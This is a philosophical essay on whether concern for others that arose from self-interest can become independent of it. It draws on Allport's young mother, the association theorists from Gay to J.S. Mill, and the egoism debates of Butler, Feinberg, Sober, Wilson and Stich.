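# Can Concern for Others Become Independent of the Self-Interest That Produced It?

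## What does it mean for concern for others to become independent of self-interest?

People often start helping others to gain approval, safety or a reward, or to relieve guilt. Some later seem to care about the people they help for those people's own sake. Philosophers have argued since at least Plato's time about whether anyone really does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*. Thomas Hobbes held in 1651 that "of all voluntary acts, the object is to every man his own good". Joseph Butler, David Hume and Adam Smith thought that people sometimes also aim at the good of others. The narrower question here is whether concern for others that began in self-interest can later become independent of it.

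The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, described a young mother who never wanted her child. She dreads the drudgery and may feel nothing for the baby, or even hate it. She cares for it because she fears the law and what the neighbours will say, is in the habit of doing any job well, and perhaps dimly hopes that the child will provide for her in old age. With practice the work becomes a joy, and she forgets her early reasons. Years later, none of those reasons may apply. The son may be incompetent or a criminal, and drain her money and strength. She still stands by him, even though the neighbours now criticise her for indulging him, the law would excuse her from looking after him, and she takes no pride in him.

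Allport thought that adult motives can come to operate without the motives they grew from, so that the mother's love has only a historical tie to her old fears. Her story does not establish this, because she is a type drawn from common observation, and a reader could accept every detail of her life and still wonder what she wants when she gives her son money again.

### Desires, ends and rewards

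In this literature, a desire is any state of mind that moves a person to act. Many desires come from another desire combined with a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street, and so comes to want to go there. Her desire to go to the bar is instrumental, meaning that she has it only because she believes going there will help satisfy another desire. An ultimate desire is a desire for something as an end, and it does not depend on any such belief. Chains of instrumental desires cannot run in a circle or go on forever, so anyone who has instrumental desires also has at least one ultimate desire.

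When the mother first feeds her baby so that the neighbours will not talk, her desire that the baby be fed is instrumental. *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016) points out that a desire can change from instrumental to ultimate over time, or the reverse. It also notes that one person can have several ultimate desires, and that these can conflict.

Desires also differ in whose well-being they are about. Self-regarding desires are about the desirer's own well-being, as when someone wants to be rich. Other-regarding desires are about someone else's, as when someone wants a friend's pain to stop. Some desires are both, such as Garson's example of wanting a house for himself and his wife, and some are neither, such as wanting the universe to last forever. A few are hard to classify. If the mother wants her son rescued and wants to be the one who rescues him, it is not obvious how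 much of that desire is about him.

In *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, LaFollette (1988) distinguishes the interests a self has from interest in oneself. All of the mother's interests are trivially her own, but some may still be interests in her son, so the fact that the desire is hers doesn't settle whether it is self-interested.

Psychological egoism is the claim that every ultimate desire is for one's own well-being. Egoists can agree that a mother wants her son to do well, but they deny that she wants this for its own sake. Psychological hedonism is a stricter form of egoism, on which the only ultimate ends are one's own pleasure and freedom from pain. A mother who tends her child to have security in old age fits egoism, but she fits hedonism only if she wants the security for the comfort it would bring. Neither view implies that everyone is selfish, because a desire can be self-interested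 without being selfish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* gives the example of wanting a well-deserved nap that harms nobody.

Psychologists who study learning describe the same cases in terms of rewards. A primary reward, such as food, is rewarding without any learning. An acquired reward, such as money or praise, becomes rewarding through association with things that already are. Extinction is the weakening of a learned response when the reward that trained it no longer follows. In Allport's example, a standard one, a dog that has learned to salivate at a bell will stop doing so unless food comes with the bell at least some of the time. The mother is a puzzle by that standard, because the neighbours' good opinion, an acquired reward that helped to train her, has turned into criticism and she has not stopped.

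### Origin, aim and support

A sceptic might say that the mother came to love the boy only because looking after him once benefited her, that she does it only for her own peace of mind, or that she would soon stop if she got nothing out of it. All three claims seem to diminish her devotion, but they answer different questions, and any one of them could be true while the other two were false.

The remark about what she once gained concerns the motive's origin, which is not in dispute here because Allport stipulates that the motive began selfishly. The remark about peace of mind concerns its aim, meaning what she now wants and whether she wants it as an end. The remark about giving up concerns its support, meaning what now sustains the motive. Garson distinguishes aim from support by separating the content of a desire from the mechanism that maintains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's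 *Egoism* (2002) likewise distinguishes the history of a desire from what would happen to it if its link with the person's welfare were broken.

Acquired concern for others might be independent of self-interest in two senses. It has independence of aim when the person wants the other's good as an end and no longer as a means to her own. It has independence of support when it would last even if it stopped bringing her any self-regarding reward.

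The word "any" makes the requirement about support strict. Allport removes the mother's outward rewards and her pride, but she may still enjoy her son's company on a good day, or enjoy picturing him reformed. Her concern is independent of support only if it would continue without those pleasures too, and a description of her actual life can't show that directly.

Concern can have either kind of independence without the other. Suppose the mother wants her son to flourish for his own sake, with no thought of what she will get from it, but this desire would fade over the years if nothing about him ever gave her pleasure. Her concern is then independent in its aim but still depends on that pleasure for its support. She need not know about this dependence or count the pleasure among her reasons for caring.

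Conversely, concern for others can outlast its rewards and still be instrumental, because the belief it rests on can outlast the facts that once supported it. Garson discusses a suggestion by the philosopher Stephen Stich about a parent who cares for her children only because she believes that their welfare will bring her pleasure, and whose belief is so entrenched that no contrary evidence can dislodge it. If Allport's mother were like this, she might go on for decades expecting comfort from a son who never gave her any, and her concern for him would still be a means to her own good.

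Which kind of independence matters depends on who is asking. If the son has to rely on her, he has most reason to care whether her help will last. Someone who wonders whether she loves him is asking about her aim. Both matter to people who design institutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if egoists are right, the only way to get people to help one another is to give them a selfish reason. Suppose instead people do want each other's good as an end, but the desire fades when it goes unrewarded. The designers would no longer have to offer each helper a selfish motive, but they would still have to make sure that helping benefited the helpers over the long run.

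### Four conditions the mother might be in

The mother may still be treating her son's good as a means, because new self-interested motives could have replaced the ones she lost. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story in which Abraham Lincoln was arguing that everyone is ultimately self-interested when he broke off to save some piglets from drowning. When challenged, he said he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. The mother may also be helping for her own peace of mind. Allport's list of the rewards she has lost covers the neighbours, the law, her pride and her old age, but not her conscience. If she helps only to avoid guilt, another way of avoiding it would serve her equally well. LaFollette likewise says that a person who seeks her own interest, unlike one who wants to help, would gladly stop helping if she could get the same satisfaction elsewhere.

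Or the mother may now want her son's good as an end, while the satisfaction she gets sustains that desire. LaFollette's example is a woman who cooks a special meal to make her husband happy. She will probably be pleased afterwards, and could have predicted it, but she did not cook in order to be pleased. LaFollette nevertheless thinks that people naturally cut back on any activity, including moral activity, that never satisfies them. In this case, the mother's concern would be independent of self-interest in its aim, but it would still depend on the occasional pleasure she takes in her son for support.

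The mother may also have no present concern for her son, only a habit of helping him. A habit here is a response that a situation triggers because of past reward, whether or not the person still wants the result. Gęsiarz and Crockett (2015), in *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior*, contrast it with goal-directed action, in which a person chooses an act for its expected outcome. In an experiment they use to illustrate the difference, rats learn to press a lever for sweetened water, and the experimenters then pair the water with a chemical that causes nausea. Rats with little training stop pressing, but rats with a great deal of training continue even though they no longer want the water. Gęsiarz and Crockett think that some human helping works like this. On this account, the mother cooks for her son and gives him money because his appearance at the door triggers those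 responses.

Habit can look like stubborn devotion from the outside, so persistence alone is weak evidence of care. A habit also may not last forever without reward. On the model that Gęsiarz and Crockett favour, the brain stores a value for each action and adjusts it slightly whenever the outcome is better or worse than expected, so enough disappointments should weaken a habit. A habit can resist a sudden change in what the person wants and still depend on reward in the long run.

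The remaining condition is an end that needs no reward. The mother wants her son to do well for his success's own sake, and would go on wanting it even if thinking of him brought her only pain. Her concern then has both kinds of independence. She may still get a good deal of happiness from him, as long as her concern doesn't depend on it. Her concern also doesn't have to be permanent. If she lost it through illness, or because something he did changed her mind about him, that wouldn't show that it had depended on reward.

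A real mother could be in more than one of these conditions at once. She might want her son's good as an end, also want relief from guilt, and do half of what she does for him out of habit. Egoists can accept the guilt and the habit, but they must deny that she or anyone else ever wants another person's good as an end. A single acquired desire of that kind would refute egoism, even if satisfaction kept the desire alive, because egoism is a claim about the aims of all ultimate desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the opposing view, psychological altruism, as the claim that some ultimate desires are altruistic. Finding that this mother used her son as a means to her own comfort would therefore do almost nothing to show that altruism is false.

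Helping from habit is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts egoism as false if habit produces some helping, because such helping does not come from an ultimate desire. That follows if egoism is a theory of all behaviour. But the definition above makes egoism a claim about ultimate desires, so a mother who acts from habit is not a counterexample, because no ultimate desire motivates her act.

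Egoism and altruism can also both be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, of a madman whose ultimate desire is that someone hold a chimpanzees' tea party in the cathedral. He does not want it for his own enjoyment, and might provide for it in his will. His desire is not for his own well-being, so egoism is false, but it is not for anyone else's either. The mother could be a more ordinary example. Suppose she stands by her son because she believes a mother must, and she wants to do her duty as an end in itself. She would no longer be acting from self-interest, but she would not have come to care about him for his own sake.

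## How could self-love produce love of others? The association theory from Gay to Mill

Allport's idea had a long history. British philosophers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries held that people can come to want for its own sake something they first wanted only as a means. They explained this by the association of ideas, the tendency of one thing to remind a person of another they have often experienced with it. They thought association could turn self-interest into affection for others, but they disagreed about whether such affection is disinterested, meaning that it aims at something other than one's own advantage.

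The process starts with a primary reward, such as a baby's food. At first the baby is indifferent to the nurse who brings the food. But each time her face and the food appear together, the baby associates them more strongly. Soon the sight of her brings back some of the pleasure of eating. Eventually the baby is glad to see her even when it isn't hungry, without thinking of food first.

That last step could mean that the child still values the nurse as a means to food but has stopped noticing it, much as someone who has done the same calculation many times skips the intermediate steps. That person could recover the steps if asked, and would give up the answer if one of them turned out to be wrong. Alternatively, the child may have a new desire that doesn't rest on any belief about food and would survive the discovery that the nurse will never bring any again. Only the new desire would have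 independence of aim.

### From Gay's forgotten reasons to Hartley's new affections

The Cambridge clergyman John Gay proposed the association theory in 1731, in a dissertation at the front of an English translation of William King's *An Essay on the Origin of Evil*. The philosopher Francis Hutcheson had argued that people have moral feelings and disinterested affections, implanted in them much like instincts. Gay agreed that the feelings exist but wanted to explain them without assuming they were implanted. About a century later, Sir James Mackintosh wrote in his *Dissertation on the Progress of Ethical Philosophy*, a survey for the Encyclopaedia Britannica, that Gay held our own happiness to be the true principle of all our actions. Reason accounts for the motive when people can see how helping someone serves their own happiness, and association accounts for it when they help without seeing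 this. According to *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism*, people acquire benevolent motives by associating the idea of their own happiness with the happiness of others.

Gay used the same process to explain the love of money, fame and power. Mackintosh complained that Gay treated all these cases as infirmities caused by forgetfulness and short-sightedness. If that reading is right, Gay's benevolent person is like someone who skips steps in a calculation. She has forgotten why she came to value other people's happiness, and it isn't clear that her concern would last if she were reminded.

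David Hartley, who had trained in medicine, made much more of the idea. In the preface to *Observations on Man* (1749), he says he began studying association about eighteen years earlier, after hearing that Gay thought all our intellectual pleasures and pains could be deduced from it. Hartley saw the normal course of moral growth in what Gay had explained as lapses of memory. Mackintosh reads him as holding that each stage produces something new, which is distinct from the elements that formed it, may be quite unlike them, and can become stronger than they are.

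For Hartley, concern for others begins with the pleasures of the senses. The child becomes fond of the nurse or mother who supplies them, and because so much of its early pleasure depends on other people, its fondness spreads to them too. Sympathy develops alongside this fondness. The child learns the outward signs of emotion from its own case and comes to feel something of what it sees others feel. Pity follows, then a liking for kind acts whoever benefits from them, and this liking becomes part of conscience. The last stage is love of God, which Hartley thought might eventually absorb every other motive. He wrote that a person must begin with self-interest but may end in "self-annihilation".

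Hartley also ranked the stages. He held that people enjoy as much as they can only when they prefer the later objects to the earlier ones and pursue the good of others chiefly for its own sake. On this view, a prudent person has a reason to become someone who no longer acts from prudence alone.

Prudence itself develops late on this theory. No one can want his own lasting welfare until he has particular appetites whose satisfaction would make it up, so a settled regard for oneself has to develop out of earlier desires, just as a settled regard for others does. Mackintosh thought the social affections even appear before settled self-regard. Since both develop from earlier desires, an egoist who says that self-love is natural and benevolence only learned would need some other basis for the distinction.

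The story of the nurse explains how a child could become fond of her, but not how the child could become concerned for her. The baby may love to have her near and not mind that she is exhausted. For association to produce concern, the nurse's wellbeing, and not just her presence, has to regularly accompany the child's pleasure. Gay's formula includes the right object, since it links one's own happiness with the happiness of others. Hartley's account of sympathy suggests how the link might form, because a child who feels bad when the nurse winces will feel better when her pain stops. But the relief is the child's own, and a further transfer would have to occur before the child wanted her comfort whether or not it brought any relief.

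### What the miser was supposed to prove

The evidence for such transfers came from everyday observation, and the favourite case was the miser. He first wants money for the pleasures it can buy. Later he loves the hoard more than anything it could buy, and gives up those same pleasures to add to it. Mackintosh thought it an excellent example because hardly anyone believes that people are born loving money, although the Scottish judge Lord Kames thought there was a hoarding instinct. The change also happens late enough in life for people to remember it. The acquired passion also opposes the desires it came from, and is strong enough to overcome them. Mackintosh concluded that goodwill might detach from self-regard in the same way and then overpower it.

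This is quite a good argument for possibility. If money can change from a means into an end, we would need some special reason to think that other people can't. But the argument doesn't show that anyone's goodwill did arise this way, and the miser may not love money for itself. He may be terrified of poverty and still want money as a means to safety, or he may be saving out of habit. Even if he does love money for itself, he wants nothing for the money's sake, so he is a better model for the baby's fondness than for concern.

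### Mackintosh and James Mill on whether the product is disinterested

Mackintosh disliked the word "association" because it suggests separate things tied together that one could easily untie. He compared the process to a chemical combination, in which substances form a new one with properties that none of them had. Similarly, an affection might form out of entirely personal pleasures and have nothing personal left in it. He criticised Abraham Tucker, an eighteenth-century country gentleman who had adopted Hartley's theory, for writing too often as if the selfish elements were still present in the new desire and people could recall them when convenient, like skipped steps in a chain of reasoning.

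The philosopher James Mill believed in association as firmly as Mackintosh did, but attacked him at length in *Fragment on Mackintosh*, published in 1835, after Mackintosh's death. Part of the attack defends Thomas Hobbes. Mackintosh had objected that Hobbes made personal advantage the only possible motive by tracing every motive to pleasure and pain. Mill replied that analysing a motive does not abolish it. "Gratitude remains gratitude", he wrote, in the mind of the person who feels it, and it moves her just as it did before anyone traced it to its elements. Newton did not deny that white light was light when he discovered that it is a compound.

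Mackintosh could have accepted all of that. But James Mill also held that the social affections, though they lead directly to the good of others, consist of feelings "rooted in self". Mackintosh had argued that self-love and social affection are both secondary formations, so neither has a better claim to be the real motive. Mill asked what follows if both are formed from the same sort of elements. He said the effective way to answer the analysts would be to analyze the social affections and show that they contain something else, which Mackintosh had not tried to do.

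Their analogies suggest different views of gratitude. White light still contains its colours, and a prism can separate them, so a reader who compares gratitude to white light may expect to find a hope of benefits inside it. Water puts out fires although hydrogen burns, so a reader who compares gratitude to a chemical compound will not expect to find that hope. Neither comparison is evidence about gratitude. Deciding between them requires knowing what a grateful person wants now, and in particular whether she would stop being grateful if she learned that her benefactor could do nothing more for her. Mill's remark that gratitude remains gratitude suggests that he expected it to survive this discovery. If so, "rooted in self" describes the feeling's origin rather than the grateful person's aim, and much of his quarrel with Mackintosh is over the word "disinterested".

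The two men disagreed less about independence of support than their tone suggests, because Mackintosh was defending independence of aim. He called the mature moral sentiments entirely independent, but in the same passage he said that the affections they grew out of constantly nourish them. He thought that both general benevolence and rational self-love would perish if the appetites and affections beneath them disappeared. He did say that many acquired pleasures survive the appetites they came from, but what survives in those cases is still a pleasure.

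### Whewell's objection from strength

William Whewell, the Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, defended Mackintosh in a preface to an 1836 edition of the *Dissertation*, where he questioned the whole attempt to build affection out of self-regarding parts. Family affections, Whewell said, are usually far stronger than the sum of their supposed elements. If a son's love for his father comes from wanting the wealth, power and dignity a father can provide, it should be about as strong as those desires put together, but for most people it is much stronger. If people value friends because they need them, they shouldn't care more about the friends than about whatever they need them for. The mismatch suggested to Whewell that "the hypothetical end is not our end". He added that if love of a parent were a compound of love of power and similar ingredients, a son could sacrifice his father to gain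 more power and still be acting consistently with that love.

Both points count against the view that the old desires remain in the affection as ingredients. They are weaker objections to the claim that the affection grew out of those desires. A mother does what Mackintosh calls a thousand acts of relief and endearment, and if each leaves a trace, the child's attachment could become stronger than any desire the child now has for what she can provide. The miser is also a partial counterexample to the idea that an acquired passion cannot exceed the desires that produced it, since he has learned to love money more than everything it buys.

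Whewell saw that Mackintosh's chemical version escapes the objection, because a compound need not behave like the sum of its parts. But he thought that granting this deprived the words "association" and "analysis" of their meaning. His complaint has some force, because if the product can have any strength and any properties, then finding that people love their friends more than they need them counts neither for nor against the theory.

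### John Stuart Mill on money, virtue and happiness

James Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, gave the theory its best-known statement in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863). He tries to prove that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. His evidence that happiness is desirable is that people desire it, so he also has to show that they never desire anything else for itself. Yet he admits that they do desire other things. Some people want virtue as genuinely as they want pleasure, though fewer people want it. He even says that a mind is not in the right state unless it loves virtue for itself, even when virtue does not bring the good results that make it virtue.

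He reconciles these claims by saying that happiness has many ingredients. People want music and health, for example, as parts of their happiness rather than as means to it. Virtue does not start out as an ingredient, but it can become one, and those who love it disinterestedly want it as "part of their happiness".

Mill uses money as his illustration. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of "glittering pebbles", and its whole worth lies in what it will buy. But the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and may keep growing while the desires that money could satisfy fade. Mill says much the same of power and fame, although he allows that these bring some immediate pleasure. In each case association has turned a means into an end. Mill doesn't regard this as a failure of memory, as Gay had. He thinks life would be poor if things we were once indifferent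 to could not become sources of pleasure, and that the acquired pleasures are often more lasting than the original ones. He singles out virtue because loving it makes a person a blessing to others, while a love of money, power or fame often makes him harmful to them.

Mill then concedes that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because being aware of having it is a pleasure, being aware of lacking it is a pain, or both. Someone who felt neither would not love virtue, though he might still want it for other benefits.

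### Moore, Sidgwick and the coins

The philosopher G. E. Moore thought this passage a plain contradiction. In section 43 of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he points out that Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, so the miser's coins would literally have to be part of his pleasant feelings. Moore asks, "if these two things are not distinct, what on earth is?" In Moore's view, Mill needed pleasure to be the only thing anyone desires, had admitted that people also desire money, and covered up the difficulty by treating a mere means to an end as part of that end. This destroys the distinction between means and ends on which Mill's hedonism depends.

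Moore's version leaves out the passage of time. Mill says that people once wanted money only as a means and that some of them now want it for itself. This would be a contradiction only if he meant that both were true at the same time. The problem of the coins remains, because money is not a feeling, even when a miser wants it for itself.

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, had read Mill more charitably. He thought Mill was writing loosely for a popular audience when he called money a part of happiness, and that he meant "source of happiness", a phrase Mill also uses. On this reading, Mill is contrasting someone who values money only for what it buys with someone who takes pleasure merely in knowing they own it, without any thought of spending it.

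On Sidgwick's correction, the miser's happiness includes the pleasure of knowing that he is rich, not the money itself. This threatens the claim that association can make concern for others independent of self-interest. If the miser wants that pleasure, his money is once more a means, though to a different pleasure, and so is virtue for someone who loves it for the pleasant consciousness of being virtuous. Association would then have replaced one self-regarding aim with another.

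Mill could give a better reply by separating what a person wants from what makes him want it. He says that people desire a thing only in proportion to how pleasant the idea of it is. But a pleasant idea of gold is not an idea of pleasure, so the miser may be drawn to his gold because the thought of it delights him and still want the gold rather than the delight. On this reading, money has become an end for him, as virtue has for the person who loves it.

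With this reply, Mill can no longer strictly say that people desire nothing except happiness, since the miser desires gold. The most he can say is that people desire only things whose idea pleases them, which is too weak to support his proof that happiness alone is desirable. But his psychological account of how people acquire new ends doesn't depend on that proof.

### What happens to the desire when the pleasure goes

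On the reading most favourable to Mill, then, his account of virtue as a part of happiness gives an acquired desire independence of aim. But his concession seems to deny it independence of support, since the desire would not exist without pleasure or pain.

Mill says in the same chapter that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for one psychological fact. If so, his concession that nobody would desire virtue without finding it pleasant means only that nobody would desire it without desiring it, which is true but does not show that the desire depends on any reward. Mill does not keep to this, though. He treats the matter as a question of fact that people can settle by observing themselves and others. He also recommends strengthening a weak character by associating doing right with pleasure and doing wrong with pain until the person comes to want virtue. Pleasure can produce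 the desire only if it is something more than another name for it. So it seems fairer to read the concession as a real claim that the love of virtue lasts only as long as virtue pleases or its absence hurts.

Mill then considers people who appear to refute him. A person of confirmed virtue carries out his purposes without thinking of any pleasure they will bring. He persists even when changes in his character or the dulling of his feelings have greatly reduced that pleasure, or when the purposes bring him more pain than pleasure. Mill accepts this and explains that such a person acts from will, which is different from desire. Will is "the child of desire", and it leaves desire's control only to come under that of habit. People at first will a thing because they desire it, but once the purpose is habitual, they often desire it only because they will it.

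Habit in Mill's sense includes trivial things that people keep doing without noticing, vices that they indulge against their considered preference, and the settled purposes of someone whose habitual acts carry out what he generally intends. This last kind is wider than the triggered habits of the previous section. Unlike someone merely responding to a trigger, a person with a settled purpose can look for a new way to achieve it when the old one fails.

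The appeal to habit supplies much of the support that the other account lacks. Mill wanted people to acquire such habits because feelings are unreliable and others need to be able to count on us, as the son in Allport's example needs to count on his mother. But the pleasures in Mill's examples have only shrunk or been outweighed by pains, so the examples don't show that a virtuous will would last with no reward at all. Experiments can test whether habits outlast their rewards, and later sections take up that question.

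Mill says that we may will from habit what we no longer desire for itself. While virtue pleases a person, he wants it as an end, but that desire depends on the pleasure. If the pleasure fades, he may keep practising virtue from habit, but by Mill's own account of desire he no longer loves it. Mill's accounts of desire and habit therefore do not together explain a concern that has both kinds of independence. He remarks that we sometimes desire a thing because we will it, which suggests that a long-held purpose could keep the desire alive, but he does not explain how.

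### Loving virtue and caring about a person

Like the wish to do one's duty, a love of virtue that met both tests would not necessarily be love of anyone. Mill's lover of virtue takes pleasure in the virtue he has attained and is pained at not having attained more. He wants, as an end, to be or to act as a good person. Suppose that a stranger got the son of the mother in Allport's example out of debt before she could. If she cares about her son, she will be glad, whatever she feels about not having done it herself. If she loves her own virtue instead, she has lost an opportunity to act well, and helping her neighbour's son might replace it.

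The difference is harder to see with money, because one coin is as good as another, and a miser who exchanges his gold for more gold loses nothing. Virtue is similarly general, since it can benefit many different people. But a mother's concern for her son is about him in particular, and about how his life goes for him. Gay and Hartley came closer than the younger Mill to explaining that sort of concern, because in their accounts association attaches a person's pleasure to the happiness of others and not only to her own good conduct.

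Mill's wording allows for the distinction. He says that someone who took no pleasure in virtue might still want it for the benefits it could bring to himself or to "persons whom he cared for". Caring for people appears there as a motive separate from the love of virtue, and Mill does not explain in the chapter where it comes from.

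## Does a selfish origin make a motive selfish?

Most parents follow something like John Stuart Mill's advice on teaching virtue when they praise a child for sharing her toys and scold her for hitting her brother. An egoist can say that the child has only learned how to get praise and avoid scolding, and that as an adult she will still look after other people for what she gets out of it.

### The argument from moral education

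The American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, included this argument among the reasons people find egoism plausible, although he rejected egoism himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the belief that is meant to connect caring with reward. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. People have to learn to be considerate and to care about others.
2. They learn it through reward and punishment, and behave well only when they can see that there is something in it for them.
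3. Reward and punishment work because people want pleasure and want to avoid pain.
4. So people learn to care about others by coming to believe that caring brings rewards and prevents punishments.
5. So their care for others is a means to their own pleasure.

Some of these steps are weak. Feinberg's egoist notices that moral teaching "usually" relies on pleasure and pain, but egoism is a claim about everyone's ultimate desires, and what usually happens can't establish that. The encyclopedia raises the same objection and mentions research on infants suggesting that some concern for others needs no such teaching. The fact that rewards work shows only that children want them. A girl who will share her toys for a biscuit wants the biscuit, but she may also want her brother to have a turn. She may also never have believed that sharing brings rewards, because a reward can strengthen a response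 without the learner seeing that response as a way to get the reward.

But suppose the egoist is right that the girl, at five, shares only because she believes sharing earns praise. At thirty she sits up all night with a sick friend. The egoist concludes that she is still after praise, or something like it, but the premises so far describe only how she learned. The egoist also needs the premise that a motive keeps the aim of whatever produced it.

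Drawing the conclusion from her history alone, without defending the premise that motives keep their first aims, commits the genetic fallacy, which is the mistake of inferring what something is like now merely from how it came about. ("Genetic" here refers to origins, not genes.) The premise is doubtful because the aims of motives seem to change quite often. It also has consequences that egoists should dislike. Imagine a boy who gives away his sweets because he likes other children to be happy. He discovers that generous people are popular, and by the age of forty he gives to charity only to win elections. If motives kept their first aims, his donations would still be acts of kindness. If his motive has instead become selfish, then the girl's motive could also have changed.

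Feinberg says that whether an action is selfish depends on the objective of its motive, not on the motive's origin. He is answering a different argument, that all my motives must be selfish because they are all mine, but his point applies just as well to motives that come from training.

Feinberg also grants the egoist that reward and punishment are probably indispensable in moral education. But he worries about children who learn nothing else, since a child who thinks that the only reasons to behave well are punishment and reputation has no reason to do so when she is sure nobody will find out. He thinks moral education succeeds when it produces people who will do what is right simply because it is right. However often teachers achieve this, their methods don't take egoism for granted, because they can use reward and punishment without assuming that children will always need them.

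### Butler on the pleasure of helping

The egoist might drop the argument about childhood and point out that the woman still benefits from helping, since she enjoys seeing her friend recover. Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop, answered this in his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726. He said people enjoy eating food more than they would enjoy swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure comes from getting something they already wanted. In the encyclopedia's example, a runner who comes second will be happy about it only if she wanted to finish in the top three. If pleasure at a friend's recovery works in the same way, the woman must already have wanted her friend to recover.

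Abraham Lincoln said that he had rescued some piglets for his own peace of mind. Feinberg asks how saving them could have given him any peace if he had cared nothing for them. Lincoln seems to have been troubled by the pigs themselves, and not just by the sow's noise, because he said that he would have been uneasy all day, and his coach would soon have been out of earshot.

Even so, the argument shows less than Butler's admirers have thought. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson pointed out in *Unto Others* (1998) that it doesn't establish which desires are ultimate. Someone who enjoys a meal may well have wanted the food first, but she may have wanted it for the pleasure. Likewise, the woman may want her friend to recover because she expects the recovery to please her. If Butler insisted that she wants it as an end, he would be assuming what egoists deny.

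Feinberg would ask why the recovery should please her at all unless she wanted it for its own sake. For acquired concern, the association theorists give the egoist a possible answer. Hartley's child finds the nurse's face pleasant because it has so often come with food, and the child need not have wanted to see the face beforehand. Similarly, years of praise for comforting people could make the sight of a comforted person pleasant, and the desire to comfort people could come afterwards. Feinberg himself allows that pleasant sensations, such as the feel of the August sun on a beach, don't depend on a prior desire. He says only that the satisfaction of getting what one wants does. So Butler's argument is weakest for the people who matter most here, those whose pleasure in others' good may be a product of training.

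Butler's point works better as a defence. Egoists often argue that because people enjoy helping, they must help for the enjoyment. Feinberg answers them with an example from William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). An ocean liner burns coal all the way across the Atlantic, but that doesn't mean the purpose of the voyage is to burn coal. The comparison also holds if pleasure causes people to help, since coal drives the ship. Pleasure might drive every kind act a person performs without being her goal.

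A liner that runs out of coal will stop, however, so a helper who resembled it would have an independent aim but would still need support to keep helping. The comparison also makes aims seem easier to identify than they are. We know where a liner is going because its owners sell tickets to New York. There is no similar public record of the purpose of a kind act, and even the person who performs it may be mistaken about why she did.

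### Why selfish genes need not make selfish parents

Evolution can seem to give all our motives a selfish origin, even those nobody had to teach us. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins urged people to teach generosity because "we are born selfish". According to the encyclopedia, he called genes "selfish" only as a metaphor, and in a later edition he asked readers to ignore sentences like the one quoted here.

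Genes don't have aims. Suppose that a gene makes parents slightly more likely to feed and protect their young. More of those young survive, many of them carry the gene, and it becomes more common. This process depends on what the parents do. They might do it because they want the child to be safe, with no further aim, and they don't need to know that genes exist. Similarly, people may get thirsty only because drinking helped their ancestors survive and have children, but a thirsty person wants water. The philosopher Simon Blackburn calls it the "biologist's fallacy" to infer people's real motives from the success of their genes.

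Biologists use the word "altruism" in a different sense, which adds to the confusion. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, defines behaviour as evolutionarily altruistic if it lowers the organism's own inclusive fitness and raises another's. Inclusive fitness is roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes in later generations, including copies passed on by its relatives. By this definition, even a plant can be altruistic, though it has no desires. A mother who exhausts herself for her baby usually isn't altruistic in this sense, even if she wants only the baby's welfare, because her care helps to spread her own genes.

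### Sober and Wilson's two parents

If selection depends on what parents do, it could also have produced parents who look after their children for the pleasure of it. Sober and Wilson tried to work out which kind of parent was more likely to evolve. Their hedonist parent ultimately wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, but she feels good when her children do well and bad when they do badly. Their altruist parent wants her children to do well as an end. (She may want pleasure too.)

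Sober and Wilson compared the two designs in three respects. One was availability, because selection can only spread traits that already exist in a population. Both parents have beliefs and desires, so Sober and Wilson saw no reason why either design should have been less available to our ancestors. They thought the designs would also use about the same amount of energy, since the parents want different things but use the same mental machinery to want them. As Garson illustrates, representing someone else eating ice cream presumably takes no more effort than representing oneself eating it.

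That left reliability, where Sober and Wilson thought the altruist had a clear advantage. She only has to notice that her child needs help and work out what to do. The hedonist also has to feel bad about the child's trouble and believe that helping will make her feel better. That bad feeling might sometimes be absent or too weak. She also has to get more pleasure from a thriving child than from chocolate ice cream or a massage, or she will neglect the child for them. Sober and Wilson added that a parent with both kinds of motive would have a backup if one failed.

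Stich was unimpressed by most of this. He argued that fear also depends on a feeling that has to come at the right time and in the right strength. The sight of a tiger, for example, has to frighten people more than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. We could have evolved an ultimate desire to protect ourselves whenever we believe we are in danger, instead of fear. We evidently didn't, so dependence on a feeling can't be much of a handicap. Backups also have drawbacks, and evolution often doesn't supply them, as with the heart and liver.

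Stich took another of Sober and Wilson's arguments much more seriously. A hedonist helps her child only because she believes that helping will make her feel better, or that she will feel bad later if she doesn't help. If she nurses the child through illness after illness and feels no better, she should lose that belief, and with it her desire to help. Sober and Wilson said that she would keep the desire only if she were the victim of an "unalterable illusion". Stich noted that a single disappointment might not change her belief, because she might conclude that she had chosen the wrong way to help. But he agreed that a parent whose care depends on an ordinary belief about her own feelings is in danger of losing that care, and that an altruist doesn't have this problem.

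Stich replied that evolution might have supplied the illusion. Some mental states guide our thinking as beliefs do but hardly respond to evidence. Stich calls them sub-doxastic, meaning below the level of belief. On Noam Chomsky's theory of language, for example, speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't consciously inspect, and they go on following them even if they have the wrong theory of what the rules are. If the hedonist's assumption that helping will make her feel better were of this kind, she would be as dependable as the altruist. Stich claimed only that Sober and Wilson hadn't ruled this out, not that real parents are like this.

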